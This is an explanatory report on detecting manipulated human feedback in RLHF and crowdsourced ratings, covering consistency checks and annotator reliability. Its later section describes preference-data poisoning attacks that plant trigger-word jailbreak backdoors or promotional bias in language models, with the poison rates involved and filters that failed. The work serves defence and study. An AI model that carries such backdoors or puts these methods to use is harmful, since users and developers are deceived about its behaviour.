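# Detecting coordinated manipulation of human feedback by checking related signals against each other

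## How human feedback is aggregated and what a consistency check tests

AI developers and online platforms collect human feedback, meaning the ratings, comparisons and labels that people give to chatbot answers, products, posts or papers. They combine many people's reports into one aggregate, such as a score, a ranking or a trained model. Because the aggregate can determine which product a shopper sees first or how a chatbot answers a political question, some people have a reason to misreport. One person among thousands can usually change the aggregate only a little, but more change is possible with a coalition, meaning a group of people or accounts that coordinate their reports, even if one person controls all the accounts.

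Organisations rarely have correct answers to check these reports against. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, time pressure and some ambiguity, on which two reasonable annotators may disagree. A consistency check tests whether two or more related signals fit together as they would if the reports were honest, so it can be used without knowing the correct answers.

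### From comparisons to scores

The best-known use of human feedback in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show annotators a prompt with two answers, record which answer each annotator prefers, and use these preference pairs to train a reward model. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Finally, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

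Annotators often answer on a five-point or eight-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce this to a choice between A and B before training, which discards the strength of the preference. The chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly. Developers also now take many preference labels from other AI models, because they cost far less than human ones. Where developers still use human pairs, a false one affects the language model with or without a reward model, and it can change answers to prompts that no annotator saw.

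The step from pairs to scores usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model. Every item has a score, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Suppose A's score a is 1.5 and B's score b is 0.7. The difference is 0.8, so A should win 69% of its comparisons with B. The odds are then 69 to 31, or about 2.2 to 1, and their natural logarithm is also 0.8. In this model the score difference always equals the log-odds, which makes the arithmetic of a consistency check easy. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the difference and the predicted win rate unchanged.

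Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on score differences, and recommends the Bradley-Terry model for its simple loss function, not as a full account of why preferences vary. In a training step, each record pulls on the score difference with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite outcome. If A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, a record that A won pulls the difference up with a strength of 0.31, while a record that B won pulls it down with a strength of 0.69. At this difference, a false report against the prevailing view pulls more than twice as hard as an honest report that agrees with it.

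Leaderboards use much the same arithmetic to turn votes into a ranking. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or for a tie. The site then fits one score to each model and sorts the models by score. Unlike a leaderboard, a reward model must also score texts that nobody has compared, and *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the data do not fully determine those scores.

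### Careless, dissenting, strategic and poisoned reports

An annotator whose reports look odd may be careless, strategic, part of an honest minority, or a poisoner. A filter based only on how far the reports are from the average will not distinguish these cases.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how well common filters find spammers, the careless annotators who click through a task to get paid. It used two datasets whose original collectors had already identified the spammers from several kinds of evidence. One held harm ratings of 350 items by 123 annotators, 19 of them spammers. The other was an opinion survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers. Each filter ranked the annotators by reliability, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked first. On the survey, no filter at any setting classified people more accurately than removing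 nobody. On the harm ratings, two of the three filters did, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2–4%.

The filters failed because they were based on a wrong assumption about how spammers behave. They worked far better on simulated spammers who answered at random than on those who always gave the most common answer. Most real spammers had answer patterns indistinguishable from honest ones, and the few who stood out gave nearly fixed answers. The people with varied and unusual answers were often sincere dissenters, and the filters removed them.

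Standard aggregation models can misrepresent minorities who honestly disagree with the majority. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, split 80 to 20 between a majority and a minority who held different true opinions on some of 500 items. As the share of divisive items rose, the standard models stayed accurate about the majority but became steadily less accurate about the minority. The paper's model estimates a separate true label for each group, and its estimates of individual competence correlated with the truth at 0.81, against 0.58 for the closest older model. This is fairer to minorities, but it could also protect a coalition that passed itself off as a group, because the model requires each annotator's group as input and treats systematic disagreement between groups as genuine.

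A strategic annotator misreports an opinion to move the aggregate towards a preferred result. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An honest annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with that person's true scores, while a strategic annotator replaces these with invented scores, picked so that the trained system ends up closer to what the annotator really wants. They prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the outcome of one existing RLHF method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the annotator claims a strong preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about, and so gains leverage over the features that people do care about. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds a limit to this result. If annotators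 can misreport only which answer they prefer, and not how strongly, RLHF approaches a voting rule under which annotators gain nothing by lying.

Aggregation can be designed so that no annotator gains by lying, which would make detecting liars unnecessary. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any such method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best attainable average satisfaction in the worst case. They also offer a median-based method that comes close to removing the incentive to lie, under stronger assumptions about the range of possible outcomes and how much of that range each annotator's comparisons cover. Detection is still useful where those assumptions fail.

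Poisoners want the trained model to behave in a particular way, which may have nothing to do with their own tastes. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can flip a limited number of preference labels but cannot change the texts, and who aims to promote or demote chosen outcomes. Such an attacker might join the annotation workforce, pay existing annotators, or compromise their devices. Most of the data stays honest, so an account's overall record can look ordinary. Wu and colleagues argue that even a person who reads the flipped labels one by one cannot reliably identify them, because each may simply express an unusual preference.

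A strategic annotator or a poisoner can act alone. Manipulation is coordinated when reports depend on each other in a way that the items do not explain. Honest annotators also agree with each other, since they read the same answer and share some standards, but members of a coalition agree because they share a target. The dependence may appear as accounts that vote on the same obscure items within the same hour, or that make the same uncommon mistakes. These patterns can also have innocent causes, such as a common guideline or a forum that links to a poll, and members of a coalition may divide the work so that they seldom visibly agree. Besides adding weight to a false report, coordination can undermine the many checks that judge a person by what other people reported, because some of those people belong to the coalition.

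### Five kinds of check

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "consistency" to describe whether a reward model can match answers to the correct prompts when two prompts are similar. The checks below instead concern the people who supply the feedback.

| Signals compared | Example of a misfit |
|---|---|
| One person's answers to the same question | An annotator prefers A to B on Monday and B to A on Friday |
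| Three or more linked comparisons | A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A |
| Different people's reports on the same items | One annotator calls "safe" forty answers that nearly everyone else calls "harmful" |
| One kind of signal and another | An annotator rates A at 80 and B at 40, then chooses B; a bank reports cheap borrowing while the market charges it dearly |
| The aggregate distribution and a reference | Nearly all of a product's ratings are five stars, while similar products show a spread |

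The simplest consistency check is to ask the same person the same question twice, which mostly catches carelessness. Honest people contradict themselves often enough that a single contradiction is weak evidence of manipulation, and a manipulator who answers by a fixed rule will pass.

Measuring agreement between people requires a more complex method, since a simple majority vote gives an expert and a spammer equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on medical records, where several observers may report different things about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their method starts with a provisional guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and uses it to estimate how often each observer makes each kind of mistake. It then re-estimates the true answers, giving more weight to observers with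 low error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

Weighting annotators by accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose two annotators, each right 60% of the time, call an answer safe, and a third, right 90% of the time, calls it harmful. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the evidence for "harmful" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the evidence for "safe" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the odds are four to one that the answer is harmful.

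The calculation assumes that, given the true answer, annotators make mistakes independently of one another. A coalition violates this assumption. If three of the five people who label every item vote as a bloc, the method's first estimate of the truth is the bloc's answer. The method then rates the bloc as perfectly accurate and lowers its rating of the two honest annotators wherever they disagree with the bloc, and iteration makes this error worse.

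A similar weakness affects pairwise data. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) recommends computing the items' scores from everyone except the rater under investigation, then checking whether that rater's choices follow the score differences. An attentive rater with enough comparisons should show a clear positive correlation. A rater who keeps choosing outcomes that are unlikely given the scores deserves a closer look. Leaving one person out prevents that person's own reports from influencing the scores used to check them, but if the rater has nine confederates, their reports still influence those scores.

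Comparing different kinds of signal is more promising against a coalition when the second signal is expensive to fake. For example, trading at a false price loses money, while giving a false rating is free. There must also be a reason to expect the two signals to agree, since a person may sincerely rate one answer higher but choose the other because it is shorter. Comparison with a reference distribution requires no information about individuals, but it depends entirely on the reference. A product with an unusual audience can have an unusual but honest distribution, and if sellers of the "similar" products used as the reference also cheat, the comparison will not detect the manipulation.

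### The transitivity check in full

Transitivity is the only one of the five checks that follows directly from the Bradley-Terry model, because score differences must add up. If A beats B by 0.8 in log-odds and B beats C by 0.5, then A should beat C by 1.3, a win rate of about 79%. Suppose the observed margin is only 0.2, a win rate of 55%. A still beats C, so a search for cycles finds nothing, but the margins are inconsistent, with a residual of 1.3 − 0.2 = 1.1.

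Whether a residual of 1.1 is large depends on the number of votes. With 100 votes on each pair, the standard error of the residual is about 0.36, so 1.1 is about three standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. With 20 votes on each pair, the standard error is about 0.8, and chance could easily produce a residual of 1.1.

A real table of comparisons contains many triangles, and most pairs may be missing. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) presents HodgeRank, a method that analyses the whole table at once. It takes the average preference for each pair, for example in log-odds, and uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best fit the table, giving more weight to pairs that more people compared. The differences between those scores are the part of the table that a ranking can explain. The remainder is purely cyclic,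 meaning that its preferences run in loops and favour no item over the rest.

For the three items above, with equal weights, the best-fitting scores are 0.33 for A, −0.10 for B and −0.23 for C. They imply differences of 0.43 between A and B, 0.13 between B and C, and 0.57 between A and C.

| Pair | Observed | Explained by scores | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.43 | +0.37 |
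| B over C | 0.50 | 0.13 | +0.37 |
| A over C | 0.20 | 0.57 | −0.37 |

Three equal pieces of 0.37, running from A to B to C and back to A, make up the residual of 1.1. This cyclic part accounts for 43% of the table's sum of squares. Jiang and colleagues call the size of this remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They divide it into cycles of three items and longer loops, because a table with missing entries can be consistent on every triangle but inconsistent around a loop of six. They also point out that the same equation applies to currency markets. If the exchange rates around a triangle of three currencies don't multiply to one, a trader can profit by trading around it, and the logarithm of that profit is the residual.

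The least-squares method splits the residual equally among the three figures, so the split does not show which figure is false. If exactly one is false, the true value could be 1.3 for A over C, −0.3 for A over B, or −0.6 for B over C. Any one of these corrections removes the residual completely. To choose among them, an investigator needs other evidence, such as comparisons of A, B and C with further items, or a record of who cast the votes.

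A residual can also appear when no figure is false. Jiang and colleagues stress that cycles need not be errors, because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A while every voter is consistent, and a single person who judges by several criteria can do the same. Mixed opinions can produce a residual even without a cycle. Suppose half the annotators see a gap of 2 between A and B and another gap of 2 between B and C, while the other half have no preference at all. Each annotator fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. However, the pooled votes give a gap of 0.80 between A and B, 0.80 between B and C, and only 1.05 between A and C instead of 1.60, which leaves a residual of 0.55. The check can also miss manipulation, because a coalition that agrees on one coherent set of false scores can leave no residual.

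### Measuring detection

The cases that follow use several measures of detection quality. The false positive rate is the share of honest participants whom a test flags. ROC AUC is the chance that the test gives a random manipulator a more suspicious score than a random honest participant, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.0. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged people who are manipulators, and recall, the share of manipulators whom the test flags, so it is low if either is low.

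Plain accuracy can mislead when manipulators are rare. In the harm-rating data of Fleisig and colleagues, a filter that removed nobody classified 85% of the annotators correctly. When manipulators are rare, even a test with a low false positive rate can flag mostly honest people. For example, if 100 of 10,000 annotators are manipulators, a test that catches 80% of manipulators and wrongly flags 5% of honest annotators will flag 80 manipulators and 495 honest annotators. Its precision is 14% and its F1 is 0.24. If half of the annotators were manipulators, the same test would have a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.86. Its AUC would be the same in both populations, so AUC alone doesn't show how many of the flagged annotators are honest.

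## How often honest annotators contradict themselves: the PRISM and PluriHarms data

Comparing people's answers with their earlier ones can expose manipulation only if honest people are more consistent than manipulators. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores annotators gave when they rated nearly the same thing twice. Few preference datasets allow this, because the same person rarely sees the same answer again, but the researchers found two.

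*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening prompt, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). They chose mostly borderline prompts, on which they expected people to disagree. Participants had no obvious reason to manipulate either dataset, so their contradictions give a baseline for how often honest, if sometimes careless, annotators contradict themselves.

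### What counted as a contradiction

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to measure how similar prompts were in meaning, then paired similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of similar prompts | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
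| Median annotator's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Both datasets' counts include differences that are not contradictions. In PRISM, the researchers paired ratings by the similarity of their prompts, but participants were rating the answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers, and only 44 of those had answers from the same model. In the 71 pairs with different answers, the annotator may have liked one answer more. In an appendix, the researchers apply the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs and find 54.9% inconsistent, close to the median annotator's rate. This pool may also contain many pairs of different answers, since participants rated several models' answers to one opening prompt. The 44 pairs with identical answers from the same model can't be used to calculate a rate of contradiction either, because the researchers selected them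 for being inconsistent.

The PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected one prompt to get a higher harm score, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. In 106 cases an annotator did score that prompt more than 15 points higher, and the table counts these expected answers as inconsistent.

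The same paper's stricter count, which includes only serious contradictions, is more informative. On the equivalent pairs, an annotator's two scores were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of observations. One annotator gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems. On the other four pairs, annotators ranked the prompts in the wrong order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of observations. Together, these contradictions make up 11.6% of the 673 observations. Even this figure may be too high, because annotators scored one reactor prompt 15 points above the other on average and may have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

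*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small but more direct test. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, and three days later judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. They were more consistent when their original preference had been strong (73.9%) than when it had been slight (58.6%).

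These rates make it hard for a repeat test to distinguish careless annotators from honest ones. Suppose honest annotators repeat 68% of their choices and careless ones repeat 50%. If a developer showed everyone 20 pairs twice and flagged anyone who repeated ten choices or fewer, the test would catch 59% of the careless annotators and wrongly flag 7% of the honest ones.

### A few bad annotators, or most of them?

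Inconsistency was widespread. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an "inconsistency ratio" for each annotator by dividing the variance of that person's ratings within one harm theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of their ratings across random sets of prompts. A ratio of 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings of unrelated prompts. The PluriHarms annotators' average ratios formed a continuous spread, mostly below 1, with no separate cluster of bad annotators.

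Age, education, politics and other personal traits barely predicted the ratio. In the researchers' statistical model, about 11% of the variation these traits leave unexplained comes from differences between annotators, and about half comes from differences between harm themes. Clearer questions might therefore reduce inconsistency more than removing annotators would. The researchers suggest leaving greetings out of preference data, asking about accuracy and completeness separately, and offering an "unsure" option.

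### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response, and sorted the 44 strict PRISM cases among them.

| Type | Meaning | Example, with one annotator's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no opinion but has to give a score | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
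| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task or the answer | An answer that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, which may still be unsettled | An answer agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. The four types call for different treatment. A developer might discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences, fix confusing tasks, and keep genuine preferences even when they conflict.

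The counts are less reliable than the distinctions between types because the researchers could not observe what annotators were thinking and had to infer the type from the content and the scores. They assumed that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so all 18 contradictions on generic content counted as non-attitudes almost by definition. Genuine preferences are also rare in the table because the researchers looked only at inconsistent cases.

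Some invalid responses are perfectly consistent. Suppose a developer asks which answer is more helpful, meaning more useful to the person who asked, and one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative". This annotator will choose the same answer next week, after a change of wording, and with the two answers in reverse order, and their choices will be consistent across different prompts. These checks only compare an annotator's choices with each other, so they can't detect a misreading that the annotator applies every time. A colluder who always favours answers with a certain feature will pass them for the same reason. To find the misreading, a developer has to interview annotators or test whether some groups of people interpret a question differently from others.

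### What filtering does to honest people

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Their appendix supports smaller effects. They split the annotators at the median inconsistency ratio, repeatedly drew five people from each half, and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with draws from all annotators, the more consistent half gave a different label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and the less consistent half on 11. The 18.6% appears to come from adding these two counts. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' mean ratings, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

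Filtering would still shift the labels toward greater harm, because the more consistent annotators rated prompts as more harmful. Their stricter labels aren't necessarily better. A theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who scores every self-harm prompt near 95 may get a lower ratio than one who carefully separates a question about prevention from a request for methods. Dividing annotators at the median also removes 50% of them, and in the two datasets with known spammers, Fleisig and colleagues found that removing more than about 5% moved the average label on an item away from the honest average.

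When colluders are rare, a filter can flag far more honest people than colluders. In the earlier example of 100 colluders among 10,000 annotators, improving the test to catch 90% of colluders instead of 80% would flag 90 of them, along with the same 495 honest people as before. Catching every colluder would add only ten more. For colluders to make up half of those flagged, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. Giving the 585 flagged people a second, equally good test would leave 81 colluders and about 25 honest people, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. They may not be, because an honest person with unusual views may fail both tests for the same reason.

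The test may also wrongly flag one group more often than others. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the honest annotators, and the test flags 30% of the minority but 2.2% of everyone else. The overall false positive rate is still 5%, but if the developer removes everyone flagged, the minority's share of the honest annotators falls from 10% to 7.4%. Harm ratings do differ between groups. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. These differences were small, with personal traits explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% with combinations of traits included.

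### Weighting annotators instead of excluding them

A developer can also keep all annotators but give some less weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* with reliability-guided preference optimization (RGPO), which adapts Dawid and Skene's method to preference pairs. RGPO treats each judgment as a vote for A, B or a tie, and jointly estimates each pair's most probable true preference and each annotator's error rates. An annotator's reliability is their chance of voting correctly, averaged over the three possible true preferences.

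RGPO then discards the pairs it considers ties and gives each remaining pair a weight in training. Let p be the share of the non-tied votes that went to A, with each vote counted in proportion to the voter's reliability. In the default setting,

s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

weight = ½ (1 + tanh s).

Here s measures agreement, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, and the standard function tanh rises from 0 to 0.76 over that range. A unanimous pair therefore gets a weight of 0.88, and an evenly split pair gets 0.5. A pair with a 3–2 vote among equally reliable people gets 0.51, so a contested pair still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

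Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs judged by 227 annotators, and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so the researchers treated all the first-listed judgments as one person's, all the second-listed judgments as another's, and so on. They trained two small language models with three preference-learning methods, with and without RGPO, and measured how often each model's answers beat those of older GPT-4 models. RGPO improved 32 of the 36 results, 15 of them by a statistically significant margin, and the other four fell by at most 1.1 points. For example, with direct preference optimisation on MultiPref, RGPO raised a Llama model's win rate on a set of hard questions from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came with SimPO, which had performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without RGPO.

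RGPO still excludes data, but it removes pairs instead of people. It dropped 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties, compared with 12% in each under simple averaging. A low reliability score is also weak evidence against an annotator, because most MultiPref annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs.

### Honest minorities and disciplined coalitions

RGPO assumes that each pair has one true preference, so it can treat a steady difference in values as unreliability. *NUTMEG* avoids this by estimating a separate truth for each group, but it requires data on which group each annotator belongs to. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warned that weighting annotators to predict the majority label better could marginalize minority perspectives even more than a majority vote does. The win rates that Huang and colleagues report measure overall answer quality, so they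 would not reveal this harm to minority perspectives.

The researchers did not test RGPO against colluders, but its weights could help a coalition because RGPO compares reliabilities only among the people who voted on the same pair. Any pair it keeps gets the full 0.88 if all the non-tied votes agree, even when every voter has a low reliability score. MultiPref has about four judgments per pair, so a few coordinated accounts could supply all the votes on a pair. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) showed that malicious workers can greatly increase the error of related methods that give reliable workers more weight.

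Weighting annotators by how often they repeat their own choices, which Ghafouri and colleagues suggest as one option, would favour a coalition more directly. If honest annotators repeat 68% of their choices and colluders repeat all of theirs, three honest votes on a pair have a combined weight of 2.04 against 2.00 for two colluding votes, so a 3–2 majority becomes almost a tie. Excluding the less consistent annotators also favours a coalition. If colluders make up 1% of annotators and all of them pass a filter that removes the less consistent half, their share doubles to 2%.

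A check on pairs of annotators does not reward self-consistency in this way. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) calculates how often honest annotators should agree if they make mistakes independently. For example, two people who are each right 80% of the time on two-choice questions should agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 95%, their mistakes probably have a common source, which may be a coalition or values shared by an honest minority. To tell these apart, an investigator needs evidence from outside the labels, such as records of when and how long each person worked, which Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding to spam filters.

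## Poisoned preference data in language-model training

Since 2023, researchers have measured how many false preferences it takes to change a language model's behaviour. They alter a small share of a public preference dataset, train a model on the altered data, and compare it with one trained on the original. Most of this work studies the attack. The few attempts to find the altered pairs used general-purpose data filters, which mostly failed.

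### The early experiments

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an attack by annotators who both write prompts and judge answers. The attackers add a secret trigger word to harmful requests and mark the more harmful answer as better. They aim to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. The dataset held about 42,500 pairs, and the models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, or 212, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to 43%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall even when 10% of the pairs were poisoned, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

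The backdoor passed less easily from the reward model to the language model. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, the transfer required poisoning about 5% of the data. Poisoning 3% was enough when the researchers trained for two passes instead of one, or confined the poison to a single topic. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF tolerates some poison because it already has to tolerate disagreement among honest annotators. They assumed that the developer made no quality checks and used the same prompts in both stages of training.

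*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considered an attacker who can only flip labels and wants a model to write longer answers, which cost users more, without becoming noticeably less safe. The researchers' method, RankPoison, flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of test prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, or word fragments. Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. When the researchers instead chose the flips at random from pairs in which the longer answer had lost, the model gave longer answers on only 57% of prompts, and harmful answers rose to 13.7%.

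An attacker with a narrower goal can succeed by flipping far fewer labels. Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model favour one chosen answer in a safety dataset of 30,000 pairs. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90, had a success rate near 100%, although they ran this experiment only once. The attack was easy on this dataset because the same answers recur in many pairs, so a few flips could cover many of the relevant comparisons. After full RLHF training with 1% of labels flipped, the language model chose the target answer 93% of the time, up from less than 1%. The researchers report that existing defences against other kinds of poisoning barely weakened the attack on this dataset.

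Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tested an attacker who adds new pairs instead of flipping old ones. The added pairs favoured answers that praised or criticised a target such as Coca-Cola or Planned Parenthood. The researchers added 3,500 pairs to a dataset of 349,000 and 2,000 to one of 44,000. They counted an attack as successful if mentions with the intended sentiment rose over three rounds of training and reached at least 10% of answers. By this standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attacks meant to produce praise, the model mentioned the target favourably in at least 95% of its answers.

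Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, compared 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters. With 3% of the pairs poisoned, a trigger raised mentions of a chosen name by anything from 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model, and larger models were not consistently more resistant. The researchers also varied the share of poison. For one Llama 3 model and the name "Tesla", they fitted

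ln f = 143r − 7.4,

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the share of poisoned pairs. Each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the mentions by about 4.2. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect, but their formula gives little support for this at the low end. At 0.1% poison, mentions would rise only from about 0.06% of answers to 0.07%.

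### Training with and without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, appears to be easier to poison. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the same dataset as Rando and Tramèr and report that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a trigger, compared with at least 4% for PPO.

This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two methods. The PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr's experiments, which Pathmanathan and colleagues did not rerun, and the 0.5% applies only to selected pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of triggered answers from 1 to 5. After five passes of training Llama 2, poisoning 0.5% of the data with selected pairs gave a score of 3.42, about the same as poisoning 4% at random (3.43). Poisoning 0.5% at random gave only 2.26,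 no higher than poisoning 0.1% at random. Much of DPO's apparent weakness therefore comes from the selection of pairs, and a similar selection had not helped against PPO.

Selecting the pairs also requires knowledge that ordinary annotators lack. The researchers first trained a copy of the target model on clean data, then looked for the pairs that influenced it most. The best pairs for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for two other models. Without a trigger, making a model generally harmful could require poisoning as much as 25% of the data even with selected pairs, an amount the researchers call impractical. RankPoison and the attack by Wu and colleagues also had no trigger, but they needed far less poisoned data because they aimed at a narrow change.

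### What the filters caught

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested four filters on data that was 5% poisoned. Two use the training loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the recorded choice.

| Filter | Reason it might work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Poisoned pairs may stand apart in the model's internal representation of the data | No clear separation |
| Gradient clusters | Poisoned pairs may push the model's parameters in unusual directions | The clusters that were mostly poison held only one to five pairs |
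| Remove the highest losses | The model may struggle to fit false labels | Missed most of the poison |
| Remove the lowest losses | The model may fit poisoned pairs unusually well | Caught about 60% of one selected kind, but missed most of the other two kinds |

The 60% detection rate is the best in these experiments, but it would not have made the data safe. If the low-loss filter removed 10% of the pairs, as the high-loss filter did, it would remove about 1,280 poisoned pairs and 2,980 unpoisoned ones. About 850 poisoned pairs would be left, or 2.2% of the remaining data, and the same researchers had found that 0.5% could be enough. A developer would also have to know which kind of poison to expect, since the low-loss filter failed against randomly chosen pairs.

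The only defence Wang and colleagues tried against RankPoison was removing the 5% of pairs with the highest loss and retraining. The share of prompts with longer answers fell from 73.1% to 65.3%, so most of the attack's effect remained. The share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, perhaps because the filter also removed honest labels for difficult safety cases.

Training methods designed for noisy labels did little better. Fu and colleagues tested rDPO, a version of DPO that allows for mistaken labels, against an attack that made answers less helpful or less harmless when a trigger appeared. rDPO reduced the average damage only from 30.0 to 28.6 points. One likely reason is that such methods correct for random mistakes, while poisoned labels all favor the same behavior.

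*Best-of-Venom* describes its poisoned pairs as difficult to detect, but its evidence is indirect. The added answers resembled the originals in wording and meaning, and the reward model's accuracy on clean data stayed at about 72%. Baumgärtner and colleagues did not test whether a simple count of names would have exposed the attack. In the smaller dataset, all 2,000 added pairs named the target in at least one answer, so if the target were Planned Parenthood, roughly one pair in 23 would mention it. The finished models' outputs were often just as conspicuous, and the researchers acknowledge that some models mentioned the target even when it was irrelevant. An attacker who wanted only occasional mentions on selected topics would be harder to catch by counting names.

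More usefully, they found that when a clean reward model chose among the poisoned language model's answers, it rarely picked those that mentioned the target unless most of the answers did. They therefore recommend training the reward model and the language model on data from different sources. Their test was only a simulation, since they did not continue training with the clean reward model's choices. Using separate sources also gives less protection if the attacker can tamper with the reward model's data. Rando and Tramèr report that their backdoor worked even when the data for the language model's initial training was clean.

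### Why a false label on a near-tie looks honest

RankPoison was hard to filter partly because it flipped labels only among the quarter of pairs whose answers a clean reward model scored closest together. In the Bradley-Terry model, if the two scores differ by d, a label for the higher-scoring answer has a loss of ln(1 + e^(−d)). Flipping the label raises the loss to ln(1 + e^d), an increase of d. When d is small, the flip hardly changes the loss, and many honest annotators would have chosen the answer that the flipped label prefers.

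| | Near-tie (d = 0.2) | Clear case (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest annotators who choose the lower-scoring answer | 45% | 5% |
| Loss of a label for the higher-scoring answer | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Loss of a label for the lower-scoring answer | 0.80 | 3.05 |
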